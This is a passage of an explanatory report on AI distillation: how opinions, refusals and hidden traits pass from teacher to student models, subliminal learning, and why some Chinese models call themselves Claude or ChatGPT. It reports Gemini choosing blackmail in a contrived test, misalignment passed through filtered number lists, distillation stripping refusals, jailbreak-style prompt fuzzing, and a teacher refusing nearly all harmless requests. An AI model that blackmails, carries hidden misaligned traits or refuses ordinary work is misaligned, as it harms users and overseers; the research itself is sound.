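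The likely reason is that the better and worse answers in these datasets usually take the same position and differ in length, tone or wording. To check this, the researchers had a large Qwen model write two answers with opposing stances for each of 9,453 prompts. Training with DPO on those pairs did change the model's opinions, especially when the preferred answer agreed with what fine-tuning had already taught. A method that penalises any departure from the fine-tuned model barely changed them.

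Fine-tuning on an American model's answers can bring in its opinions within the first tenth of the training. Using the model as a judge, as UltraFeedback does, mostly brings in its taste in writing, unless the answers it compares disagree about something important. Preference training on ordinary pairs of answers would leave borrowed opinions largely in place, so a company that wanted to remove them would need pairs that contradict those opinions.

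### The same prompts with different teachers

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found something similar in far larger models. In an informal 2026 post, the team described taking versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained and giving them supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. The resulting models behaved much like the finished products on most of the team's tests, including those of how often they gave unsafe answers or refused harmless requests. The team limits the claim to Gemini.

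A second post describes an experiment that keeps the questions fixed and changes only the teacher, which was not possible in *Value Drifts*. Google DeepMind took 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an openly documented US model, and trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on them in four separate runs, each with answers from a different source. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers for one run, and Chinese models wrote them for the other three. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Zhipu's GLM 5.1 supplied one set each, and the last set was Olmo's own data, written by DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

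The team was looking for the source of some odd habits in Gemini. One is refusing to believe that the year is 2026 when asked to summarize a document with that date. Another is a tendency to choose blackmail in a highly contrived test where it is possible. Students trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers had both habits, while those trained on the other three sets of answers largely did not. The students' rates moved in the same direction as their teachers' but did not match them in size. A third habit, expressing distress when a user repeatedly says the answer is wrong, hardly depended on the teacher.

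Deleting the relevant examples barely helped. The Gemini or Olmo answers mentioned a date on 734 of the 10,000 prompts. The team removed those prompts from the Gemini-taught set, but the student was still confused about the date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's eliminated the confusion. The same happened with blackmail and 540 prompts involving role-play. Without the relevant examples, the student apparently relied on something it had learned from the teacher's other answers, and it took contrary examples to prevent this.

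A company preparing ChatGPT answers as training data might delete every answer that mentions OpenAI. DeepMind's evidence suggests that replacing those answers with correct ones would be safer, although the team did not test self-identification. All four students also started from Gemini 3 Flash, so the experiment does not show whether a Qwen or Kimi base model would pick up Gemini's habits as easily. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different starting weights, which the team takes as evidence against the much-discussed explanation that traits survive filtering because teacher and student share starting weights.

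### Hidden traits and shared starting weights

That explanation is subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from text unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported it in *Subliminal Learning* in July 2025, and Nature published a later version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in April 2026. In the Nature version, they told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. A program deleted every reply that contained anything besides numbers and punctuation. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining lists and asked for its favourite animal. It named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Numbers from a teacher with no instruction about owls had no such effect.

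Harmful traits could pass the same way. The group made a misaligned teacher by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which is known to make a model's behaviour worse in general. They removed 34 numbers with dark associations, such as 666, from its number lists. The student still gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. The figure was about 8% when the training data were correct solutions to school maths problems with the reasoning written out. Chinese companies are accused of collecting this type of data, reasoning traces, from Claude.

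The effect almost disappeared when teacher and student came from different models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed animal preferences to each other, probably because they share the same starting weights. Other GPT variants did not, nor did GPT-4.1 nano and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. This suggests that the number lists contained no subtle reference to owls, since any capable model should have been able to learn from one.

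The mathematics explains why starting weights matter. Suppose teacher and student begin as identical networks, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount d. On any prompt at all, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about J d, where J records how much each output changes with each weight. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

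s = η Jᵀ J d

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

s · d = η ‖J d‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student moves in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever the prompt is about. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. If the two networks start with different weights, d no longer accounts for the difference between their outputs, and the guarantee no longer holds.

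Later experiments support the limit. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) independently confirmed the animal result in Qwen2.5-7B, with some differences in the numbers. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extended it to a skill. A Qwen model trained to count letters reached 97.6% accuracy, then wrote answers to 11,000 unrelated Alpaca instructions. A fresh copy of the same Qwen model, trained on those answers, gained 16.8 points over the base model at counting letters. A control student, trained on an ordinary Qwen's answers, stayed at the base model's level, scoring 26.6%. A second run used a new teacher and a new student and trained only the attention weights, the part of the network that relates words to one another. That student gained 32.5 points, reaching 59.8%. A student from a different family, Nvidia's Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared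 with 9.3% for its control.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile even between identical models. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that uses less compute by freezing the model's weights and training a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. In their tests on Qwen and Google's Gemma, traits passed best at middling ranks, faded at high ones, and did not pass at all when the researchers trained every weight. The effect also depended on the text around the prompt. A Qwen student trained with its default system prompt, a hidden introduction that identifies it as Qwen, named the wolf in up to 50.4% of answers. Without that introduction at test time, the figure was about 13%, close to the 8.9% measured before training. OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues could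 not check the GPT-4.1 results in the same way.

A Chinese company that trains its own base model on Claude's or ChatGPT's answers is therefore unlikely to inherit traits hidden in unrelated text. Any traits its model does pick up have to come from something in the answers that a differently built model can also learn, such as a refusal, a stated view or a way of approaching a task. However, Cloud and colleagues found in small image classifiers that a student with different starting weights could still learn hidden traits if it had first been trained to match the teacher's behaviour. They suggest the same might be true of language models that have already imitated one another, but nobody has shown this for a student and teacher from different companies.

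### Safety behaviour after distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic said distilled models were unlikely to retain Claude's safeguards. Its September report makes the stronger claim that the safeguards "do not transfer" when an unauthorised lab distills Claude. It adds that a distilled model can help someone gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even if the collected exchanges contain little on those subjects. The report gives no refusal rates for Claude or any student model.

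Gudibande and colleagues appeared to find the opposite, and BELLE's score in the Tsinghua safety test suggested the same. Later experiments mostly support Anthropic's position, but their training data explain much of the difference in results.

*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) has the clearest figures. The student, Meta's LLaMA-3 8B, was fine-tuned with LoRA on answers from the medical model Meditron-7B. An automatic judge then assessed each model's responses to 50 harmful medical prompts.

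| Model | Failed to refuse | Gave a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B, the teacher | 14% | 66% |
| LLaMA-3 8B before distillation | 78% | 46% |
| LLaMA-3 8B after distillation | 94% | 86% |

The student was less safe than before training and much less likely to refuse than its teacher. The teacher, Meditron, refused 86% of the prompts but gave harmful answers to 66%, so the judge must have counted at least half of its answers as both. Meditron may have worded its answers like refusals and then helped anyway, which would make it a poor example of a safe teacher. The test also had only 50 prompts, so the rise from 78% to 94% is a difference of eight answers.

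A student that already refuses harmful requests can also lose some of that ability. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) distilled harmless tasks into safety-trained models from several families. The students became more useful but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. The paper attributes much of the increase in compliance to the prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds each request during training. All of its experiments used LoRA, though it predicts the same result with full fine-tuning.

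*DART* (2026) concerns a narrower skill, judging when people from different groups should be treated differently. The student learned the teacher's reasoning but not the restraint that kept the teacher's answers harmless. The paper hypothesizes that distillation may transfer knowledge stated in the answers but lose limits left unstated. Its remedy was to find the harmful answers and retrain the model, which was then more accurate and less toxic than the original.

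Safety can pass to a student when the developer sets out to transfer it. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher steered so strongly towards refusal that it declined nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The student did not start refusing harmless instructions, but the paper reports that it acquired the teacher's safety features. The transfer relied on the teacher correcting the student's own answers during training, so it does not show what happens when a developer has only a file of Claude's replies.

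These results are compatible because the students trained on different data. Students became more cautious when trained on everyday conversations that included ChatGPT's refusals, and less cautious when trained on medical answers or other harmless tasks. Anthropic's claim is therefore credible for the campaigns it describes but too broad for distillation in general, since a developer can ask the teacher for refusals, as the Tsinghua group did for Safety-Prompts.

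### How many refusals reach the student

Suppose a developer collects 100,000 answers from an American assistant and 2% are refusals. That share is realistic, since for 210 of the 10,000 general prompts in DeepMind's experiment, either Gemini refused or the Olmo data contained a refusal. The developer then has 2,000 refusals to train on, but if a refusal is 50 words long and an ordinary answer is 400, refusals make up only about 0.25% of the words collected.

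Refusals can still have a large effect, because they are concentrated on a particular kind of prompt. If 3,000 of the prompts ask for something risky and the teacher refused 2,000 of them, the training loss on those prompts is lowest when the student also refuses two times in three. DeepMind's results suggest that even smaller subsets matter. In one run, the team used Gemini's answers on 89 safety-related prompts, less than 1% of the data, and the student's rate of blackmail rose.

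If the developer deletes the refusals, perhaps because they make a chatbot annoying, 98,000 answers remain. They include the assistant's answers to 1,000 risky requests, and the student's loss on those is lowest when it never refuses. Removing 2% of the data therefore makes the student more compliant than its teacher.

If every prompt is an ordinary programming question, the training data contains no refusals and no risky requests that the assistant agreed to. The student keeps the refusals it learned in earlier training, except any that the new training erodes. If a company then runs its own safety training, the finished model's refusals would reflect that company's choices, and perhaps the behavior of whichever model wrote the safety data.

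Safeguards that run outside the model cannot be copied by training on its answers, whichever prompts the developer chooses. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that check requests to Claude and block those that look like part of an extraction campaign. It also bans accounts and asks some customers to prove their identity. If a classifier returned a stock notice and the developer trained on it, the student might learn to repeat the notice, but not to run the check behind it. Anthropic's statement that its safeguards do not transfer is true of these by definition, but whether Claude's learned refusals transfer depends on the training data.

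The distinction matters most for models that people can download. A Chinese company can put a filter in front of a chatbot on its own servers, but the filter doesn't come with the downloaded model. The only safeguards that do are the refusals the model learned in training.

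## Chinese models that say they are ChatGPT or Claude

A downloaded model also keeps the answer it learned to give when a user asks who made it. A neural network has no built-in record of its developer's name, so the answer comes from the training text or from a system prompt that supplies a name. A wrong answer may therefore be a trace of another company's model. Users have been posting models' wrong answers since 2023, and researchers have since asked as many as 190 models at a time who made them.

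### From Spark to Kimi

One early case was Spark, a chatbot from the Chinese speech-recognition company iFlytek. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) recount in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* that it appeared to acknowledge OpenAI as its developer. When a user asked about its API, the interface that lets other programs use a model, Spark gave a link to OpenAI's developer site. People began to suspect that Spark was ChatGPT under another name. iFlytek denied this in 2023 and blamed widely used training data, which it said contained such links.

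Li and colleagues report that ByteDance's Seed identified itself as GPT, but they don't give a date or a number of trials. The answer is consistent with ByteDance's admission that it used GPT-generated data early in Project Seed.

DeepSeek-V3 drew much more attention when it came out in December 2024. According to Neowin's *DeepSeek V3 has a problem*, it answered the English question "What model are you?" with "ChatGPT, based on the GPT-4 architecture." The AI researcher Lucas Beyer repeated the test on 27 December, and the model called itself ChatGPT in five of eight answers and DeepSeek-V3 in the other three. With only eight answers, the true rate of ChatGPT answers could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%.

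The software developer Simon Willison, in *DeepSeek v3*, reports getting a similar answer to the same question that month. When he then asked "what deepseek model are you?", the model correctly identified itself as DeepSeek-V3, but the question already included the name DeepSeek.

Larger surveys followed in 2026. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, published on the forum LessWrong early that year, covers 102 models. Each received 56 requests in English and Chinese, with no system prompt. About three dozen of the models gave another model's name at least once. This happened in 77% of responses from DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, 39% from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, 27% from StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash and 16% from DeepSeek-V3. Kimi K2.5 introduced itself as Claude when the user had only typed "hi". These rates come from an automatic search for names in the models' reasoning traces as well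 as their answers, so users may have seen fewer wrong names.

*Who do LLMs self-identify as* (mid-2026) measured whether a model keeps giving the same wrong name. It asked 190 models eight short questions in eight languages, five times each, for a total of 320 answers per model. When Kimi K2, a later release of K2, or Kimi K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude 95% to 100% of the time. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers, but those answers were spread over more than a dozen identities. The Kimi models had learned to call themselves Claude, whereas Perceptron seems to have learned no stable name.

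Models give wrong names far more often when pressed. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) tested 16 models with 12 indirect questions, which hid the request for the model's identity in stories, puzzles or pictures. If a model evaded the question, another model asked up to three increasingly direct follow-ups. MiniMax-M2.5 directly claimed a false identity in 82% of conversations, Qwen3.5-Plus in 74% and Kimi K2.5 in 61%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Nano and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast almost never did. Most of the false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Krishna and Jain call their results correlational. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of human annotators to judge the conversations, and when they checked some of its judgments, they found that it had not consistently separated direct claims from hedged ones.

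In the most recent cases, Zhipu's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 sometimes called themselves Claude. Benji Berczi and Kyuhee Kim, research fellows in the MATS programme, reported this in a study that the technology news site SoylentNews covered in July 2026. After 20 July, Kimi K3 no longer used the name unprompted. Berczi and Kim wrote that their result "is not proof of a distillation", though they believe it shows that Claude's idea of itself is embedded in the models' weights.

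### Western models with the wrong name

A chatbot that gives another model's name was not necessarily copied from that model. In December 2023 a user of the Chinese social network Weibo reported that Google's Gemini-Pro, asked in Chinese, had called itself Baidu's Wenxin model and named Baidu's Li Yanhong as its founder. According to 21CTO's *Why Did Google’s Gemini‑Pro Claim to Be Baidu’s Model in Chinese Chats?*, the conversation took place on Poe, a service that offers many companies' chatbots, and no earlier message had prompted the answer. A test on Google's own cloud platform, Vertex AI, gave the same result, so a mix-up at Poe is an unlikely cause.

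Li and colleagues describe a similar exchange with Bard, Google's earlier chatbot. When a user asked in Chinese whether Baidu had developed it, Bard said yes, and when asked whether Google had, it said no. It gave the same account when the user switched to English.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have also misidentified themselves. When asked in Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in reply to one prompt and DeepSeek in reply to another. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese. One of OpenAI's models, also asked in Chinese, answered that Anthropic had developed it.

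*Just Ask* (2026), a study of how software agents can extract models' hidden system prompts, found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer. The 11 came from nine organisations, six of them outside China, including France's Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI in the United States. Five models named OpenAI and four named Anthropic, but four named DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

Models can misidentify themselves when the question contains the wrong name. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) tested whether models favour themselves over competitors, and found that GPT-4o's preference for itself vanished when the researchers used its API instead of its website. They suspected that GPT-4o did not know which model it was without the website's system prompt, so they asked several models questions such as "Which version of Claude are you?" Both GPT-4o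 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answered that they were Claude 2.0.

| Model | Date | Prompt language | Wrong name | Trials | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | December 2023 | Chinese | Baidu's Wenxin | User reports | 21CTO |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | English | ChatGPT | 5 of 8 answers | Neowin |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | English | Claude 2.0 | No count given | Lehr and colleagues |
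| DeepSeek-V3 | Early 2026 | English and Chinese | ChatGPT | 16% of 56 requests | *Some models don't identify with their official name* |
| Kimi K2.5 | Early 2026 | English and Chinese | Claude | 39% of 56 requests | *Some models don't identify with their official name* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Early 2026 | Chinese | ChatGPT, DeepSeek | One prompt each | *Some models don't identify with their official name* |

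### The Spartacus study

Li and colleagues, half of them at Shandong University, investigated whether a model that gives the wrong name does so because its developer reused or plagiarised another model. They call it "identity confusion" when a model misrepresents its origin or identity, and they divide this into six types: giving the wrong name, linking to another company's service, claiming abilities it lacks, describing itself inaccurately, claiming a false relationship with a company, and naming the wrong creator.

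The study tested 27 models, 17 of them Chinese, using 77 questions drawn from the internet and from rewrites by a language model. The researchers often questioned models from English-speaking countries in Chinese and Chinese models in English. Another language model compared the answers with the developer's documentation. Questioning stopped at the first confused answer or when the questions ran out.

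Seven of the 27 models gave at least one confused answer. The most common error was naming the wrong creator, which made up 63.13% of all cases. Almost no model gave a wrong name outright, and Li and colleagues attribute this to companies having fixed that well-publicised problem. All three versions of Spark passed, always giving the same reply, which named iFlytek as the developer.

The 25.93% depends on which models were in the sample and how many questions they received. Three of the 27 are versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, before ChatGPT existed, so they could hardly have learned to call themselves ChatGPT. Without them the share is 29%. The study also counts a model as confused if it misidentifies itself even once. A model that does so in 1% of its answers has a 54% chance of at least one error in 77 questions and a 96% chance in 320. This helps explain why *Who do LLMs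 self-identify as* found wrong names in about 60% of its models even though the median model gave one in less than 1% of its answers.

To look for the cause of the confusion, the researchers compared how the models write. They gave the models questions from HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers, and calculated how often each model used nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. They then measured how far apart pairs of models were on these frequencies, including pairs of confused models and the models they claimed to be. They left out one confused model, Hailuo AI, because it had no API. Versions of the same model were close together. Some models from different companies were also close, including DeepSeek and Yi-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, but they were further apart on other parts of HC3. Li and colleagues concluded that the confused models were distinct from the models they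 claimed to be, and that the cause was hallucination, a model's tendency to make up false statements, rather than reuse or replication.

The writing comparison is reasonable evidence against the simplest accusation, that a company has relabeled ChatGPT as its own model, but it is much weaker evidence against distillation. A model with a different base, trained on some ChatGPT answers among much other material, could easily use nouns and verbs in different proportions from ChatGPT and still have learned to call itself ChatGPT. The researchers also assumed that developers were acting in good faith.

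Calling the error a hallucination also doesn't explain where the name came from. Li and colleagues themselves advise developers to remove conflicting references to identity from their training data, which makes sense only if the data is at least part of the cause.

The researchers also surveyed 208 users. Examples of the six types of confusion reduced people's willingness to continue using a model by 34.5% to 40.6% across all tasks, compared with 13.7% for an arithmetic mistake. About 30% of respondents thought a confused model might have plagiarised another, and 36% thought it had learned incorrect information from its training data.

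### Where the wrong name comes from

A model may give the wrong name because its developer trained it on another model's answers. If so, it should consistently give that model's name, and the fine-tuned chatbot should do so more often than its base model. The Kimi results fit the first prediction well. Kimi's claim to be Claude is also hard to explain by fame alone, since ChatGPT was the assistant most people had heard of and the name early chatbots usually gave.

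But the Kimi models' consistency in calling themselves Claude does not show whether Claude's text reached Moonshot through direct queries, a shared dataset or the web. *Who do LLMs self-identify as* found that the fine-tuned versions of Olmo called themselves ChatGPT almost as consistently as the Kimi models called themselves Claude. Olmo's training data is published, so anyone can search it for the source of the name, but outsiders cannot search Kimi's.

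Web contamination should show up in the base model, before any fine-tuning. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give the most useful figures on this in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*. They adapted GPTFuzz, a program that repeatedly rewrites prompts to get around a model's restrictions, and counted how often a model falsely identified itself as another known model.

| Model | Base version | Fine-tuned version |
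|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.8% | 8.2% |

Lee and colleagues interpret the higher rates in base models as signs of more distillation. Web contamination explains them at least as well, because a model from Meta, a US company with a large research staff, has the highest rate. Contamination would also explain why Gemini called itself Wenxin in Chinese, since much of the Chinese online discussion of chatbots in 2023 was about Baidu's. It would also explain why Claude gives other names mainly in Chinese, and Anthropic would have had little reason to train Claude on DeepSeek's answers.

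A model may also guess. In early 2023 ChatGPT was almost the only AI assistant that people wrote about, so a model trained to act as an assistant might well complete "I am" with "ChatGPT", even if it had never seen a ChatGPT answer. A guess should change with the wording of the question, as GPT-4o's did when Lehr and colleagues asked it which version of Claude it was. In Lee and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V3 falsely identified itself as another model in 25% of cases, but only 7% remained when they excluded prompts that already contained identity-related words.

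*Who do LLMs self-identify as* tested suggestibility by asking models "Are you ChatGPT?" and repeating the question for nine other real assistants and for three invented ones, such as Solace, to measure how often a model would agree to any name. Models most readily agreed that they were Qwen, followed by Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, while almost none agreed that they were Llama or Mistral. The models were therefore not agreeing indiscriminately, and their training text had made some names much more plausible than others.

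A fourth possibility is that the other model wrote the answer. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic alleged in September 2026 that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their users' requests to Claude. In that case, "I am Claude" would be accurate. Where the company publishes the model's weights, anyone can check by downloading them and running the model on another computer. If it still calls itself Claude, forwarding cannot be the explanation. Kimi K3's sudden change after 20 July could mean that Moonshot had stopped forwarding requests, but Moonshot could equally have added a system prompt or updated the model.

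The hosting service can affect which name a model gives itself. *Who do LLMs self-identify as* excluded services that added hidden text to users' prompts. It detected them by sending "hi" and checking how many tokens the service counted. Claude Opus 4.8 still gave wrong names significantly more often through Google's Vertex AI than directly from Anthropic. Testing a Chinese model through only one service could therefore give a misleading estimate of how often it calls itself Claude.

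DeepSeek-V3's answers in December 2024 are weak evidence of distillation, because training on ChatGPT's answers, ChatGPT text in its web data, or a guess would each explain why it called itself ChatGPT. Kimi's answers are stronger evidence that it had learned from text written by or about Claude, but they do not show that Moonshot got that text by querying Claude.

### When the name is correct

A correct name is even weaker evidence about distillation than a wrong one, because training on a few hundred corrected introductions can be enough to fix a wrong name. That training is unlikely to remove other things the model copied from a teacher, such as refusals or opinions. Spark's uniform reply looks like the result of such a correction.

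As an invented example, suppose half of all models trained on Claude's answers call themselves Claude, and so do one in ten other models. Someone who started with a 50% estimate that a model was trained on Claude's answers should raise it to 83% if the model calls itself Claude and lower it to 36% if it gives its correct name. Now suppose every developer adds examples of the model introducing itself correctly to its training data, which eliminates 95% of the wrong names in both groups. Only 2.5% of the models trained on Claude's answers and 0.5% of the others would then call themselves Claude. Hearing that name would still raise the estimate to 83%, but hearing the correct name would lower it only to 49.5%.

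The decline in wrong names between versions of the same model is therefore hard to interpret. Krishna and Jain found that direct false claims fell from 61% in Kimi K2.5 to 11% in Kimi K2.6, and from 74% in Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% in Qwen3.6-Plus. They suggest that the companies strengthened the newer models' identity training, but say this needs further investigation. A change in the outside data the companies used could also have produced the lower rates.

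One line in the system prompt can change a model's stated identity without any training. Lehr and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT and had it match model names to words such as "I" and "they". It associated itself with GPT rather than Gemini in 98% of its choices. When they told the same model that it was Gemini, the figure dropped to 6%. Companies normally add such a line to their own apps, so someone testing the Kimi app may see only the name that Moonshot put in the prompt.

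Developers' corrections are sometimes incomplete. *Who do LLMs self-identify as* found that Qwen2.5 models never gave a wrong name when asked in Chinese who they were, but often did in Korean, Russian and Spanish. Alibaba may have written its training examples of correct introductions mostly in Chinese and English, leaving the older associations intact in other languages.

A model can pass an identity test and still write much like another company's assistant. In a test by Lee and colleagues, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B never claimed a false identity, while DeepSeek-V3 did so in 25% of cases. But when the researchers had a language model rate, on a five-point scale, how closely each model's answers resembled GPT-4o's, Qwen2.5-72B scored 4.14 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.10.

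## Measuring how closely models' answers resemble each other

A developer can easily correct the name a model gives for itself, but the model's style shows in everything it writes. Researchers and companies have therefore compared Chinese and American models' answers for signs that one had learned from the other. Similarities are easy to find, but it is much harder to work out how similar two models would be if neither had learned from the other.

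### From two answers to a score

Lee and colleagues, who also ran the test of false identities with GPTFuzz, measured how closely 11 models' answers resembled those of GPT-4o. They took prompts from ArenaHard for general reasoning, Numina for maths problems, and ShareGPT. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o provided the reference answers, and each of the other models answered the same prompts.

A language model acting as judge received the question, GPT-4o's answer and the other model's answer. It gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for similarity in style (tone, vocabulary, punctuation), logical structure (whether the ideas come in the same order) and content (whether the answers use the same facts and examples). It then gave an overall grade from 1, very dissimilar, to 5, very similar. A model's score is its average grade.

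Suppose GPT-4o solves a maths problem by naming the unknowns, writing an equation and solving it. A model that takes the same steps in plainer language might get 2 for structure, 2 for content and 1 for style, with an overall grade of 4. The grade shows that the two answers are much alike but not why, and any two good models will give similar answers to a problem with one standard solution.

The researchers also measured how many pairs of neighbouring words the answers shared, on a scale from 0 to 1.

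| Model | Judge's score | Shared word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 4.24 | 0.269 |
| Qwen-Max | 4.17 | 0.252 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.14 | 0.250 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.10 | 0.220 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 4.05 | 0.277 |
| GLM-4-Plus (Zhipu) | 4.05 | 0.233 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 3.90 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.88 | 0.164 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.74 | 0.189 |
| Doubao-Pro (ByteDance) | 3.72 | 0.216 |
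| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.63 | 0.213 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that most well-known models show a high degree of distillation, with Claude, Doubao and Gemini as exceptions. The judge's scores for DeepSeek and Qwen support that conclusion, but the word pairs support it less strongly. By the word-pair measure, DeepSeek-V3 is barely closer to GPT-4o than Llama is, and Mistral's model is closer than either. On the maths problems, the judge rated both Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-72B (4.40) as closer to the reference than the earlier version of GPT-4o (4.31). Claude scored 4.11, almost the same as DeepSeek-V3's 4.13. The appendix gives the same scores for ArenaHard and ShareGPT, apart from rounding, so one of those two tables must be wrong.

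To check the method, the researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the evaluation data itself. Its ArenaHard score rose from 3.55 after one pass through the data to 4.22 after three. This shows that imitation raises the score, but a high score could also have other causes.

Another of their results is a better check on whether the score measures distillation. DeepSeek has openly trained a set of Qwen and Llama models on answers from its reasoning model R1. With R1 as the reference, these students scored between 3.24 and 3.78 on the maths problems. With OpenAI's o1-preview as the reference, R1 scored 4.68, higher than a later version of o1 (4.50). If the score measured distillation, R1 would have been distilled more heavily from OpenAI's model than the students were from R1. The students are much smaller than R1, which accounts for some of the difference, but a measure that gives known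 cases such low scores can hardly prove that a developer used distillation.

A low score does not rule out distillation either. ByteDance admits that it used GPT-generated data early in its model development, yet its Doubao has the second-lowest score in the table. That may only be because ByteDance removed the data in 2023, as it said it did. But *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability* found that classifiers could still partly tell a distilled student from its teacher, even though distillation had made the two more alike.

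### Similar answers from unrelated models

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) is the best-known study of how alike language models have become. It collected open-ended questions from real users and compared answers from the same model and from different models. Its main example is the request "Write a metaphor involving time", for which it reports that the models' answers fell into two clusters.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined that example in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and did not find two clusters. They also objected to the original study's baseline, which was the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles tax advice, whoever wrote them. They attribute much of the reported similarity to the models answering the same prompt. Some similarity remained after they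 allowed for this, and they leave open whether the "hivemind" is real.

The same objection applies to any claim that DeepSeek sounds like ChatGPT. The right comparison is with how much other companies' models sound like ChatGPT on the same prompts.

Shared wrong answers might seem better evidence of copying than shared right ones, because two good models should agree when they are right but can be wrong in many ways. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested this idea on 37 models, using more than 12,000 questions with ten options each. On 160 questions, every model was wrong. If the models had picked wrong options at random, the most popular one would have drawn about 23% of them on a typical question. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 chose the same wrong option.

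Models can agree this closely without any known link. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covered 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the US company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company has publicly stated a connection. The study also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Chinese models have become much more accurate, so their errors would have grown more like those of American models even if their developers had copied nothing.

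Models can choose the same wrong option without copying one another, because some wrong options are tempting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, even though copying between AI companies seems unlikely on that subject.

Lee and colleagues' scores can be used to estimate roughly how much similarity is left for distillation to explain. Llama, Claude, Gemini and Mistral's model average 3.79, which can serve as a baseline for models that share web data, training methods and tasks with GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3 scores 0.32 above this baseline, Qwen-Max 0.39, and the earlier GPT-4o, made by the same company as the reference model, 0.45. Measured from the scale's minimum of 1, the baseline accounts for about 90% of DeepSeek-V3's similarity to GPT-4o. The remaining 0.32 is only slightly more than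 the 0.27 gap between Llama and Mistral's model.

That remainder could come from training on GPT-4o's answers, or from DeepSeek's own choices about length and formatting. The baseline may also be too high, because ChatGPT text on the web has probably influenced Llama and the others too. In that case the estimate understates how much DeepSeek learned, directly or indirectly, from OpenAI's models.

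### Classifiers of style

A classifier can learn from examples to identify the author of a text. Copyleaks (2025), which sells tools for detecting AI-written text, announced in March that 74.2% of texts from DeepSeek-R1 matched the style of OpenAI's models. It trained three classifiers on texts from Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's models, and counted a match only when all three agreed. It reported a false-positive rate of 0.04%.

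That rate covers only mistakes about who wrote a text. To measure how often the method would wrongly indicate distillation, Copyleaks would have had to test it on models with known training histories. The only control it names is Microsoft's Phi-4. The classifiers disagreed on 99.3% of Phi-4's texts, and Copyleaks took this as confirmation that Microsoft had trained the model independently.

Phi-4 was a poor choice of control. Lee and colleagues describe it as "explicitly designed for GPT distillation", and other researchers cite it as an example of distillation. If they are right, the classifiers missed a model that had learned a great deal from GPT, which undermines the method. The announcement does not give the number of texts or the prompts, and it links DeepSeek's training claims to Nvidia's $593 billion one-day fall in market value. R1 may well write like OpenAI's models, but the 74.2%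 figure does not show that DeepSeek trained on their answers.

Sam Paech, who maintains the EQ-Bench benchmark, compares models by their word choice in *using slop forensics to determine model ancestry* (2025). He has each model produce creative writing, records the words and phrases that are unusually frequent in its writing or unique to it, and feeds these profiles into a program that biologists use to draw family trees. The comparison suggested that R1-0528, the version of R1 that DeepSeek released in May 2025, had moved from OpenAI's style towards Gemini's. Paech thought DeepSeek had probably switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's.

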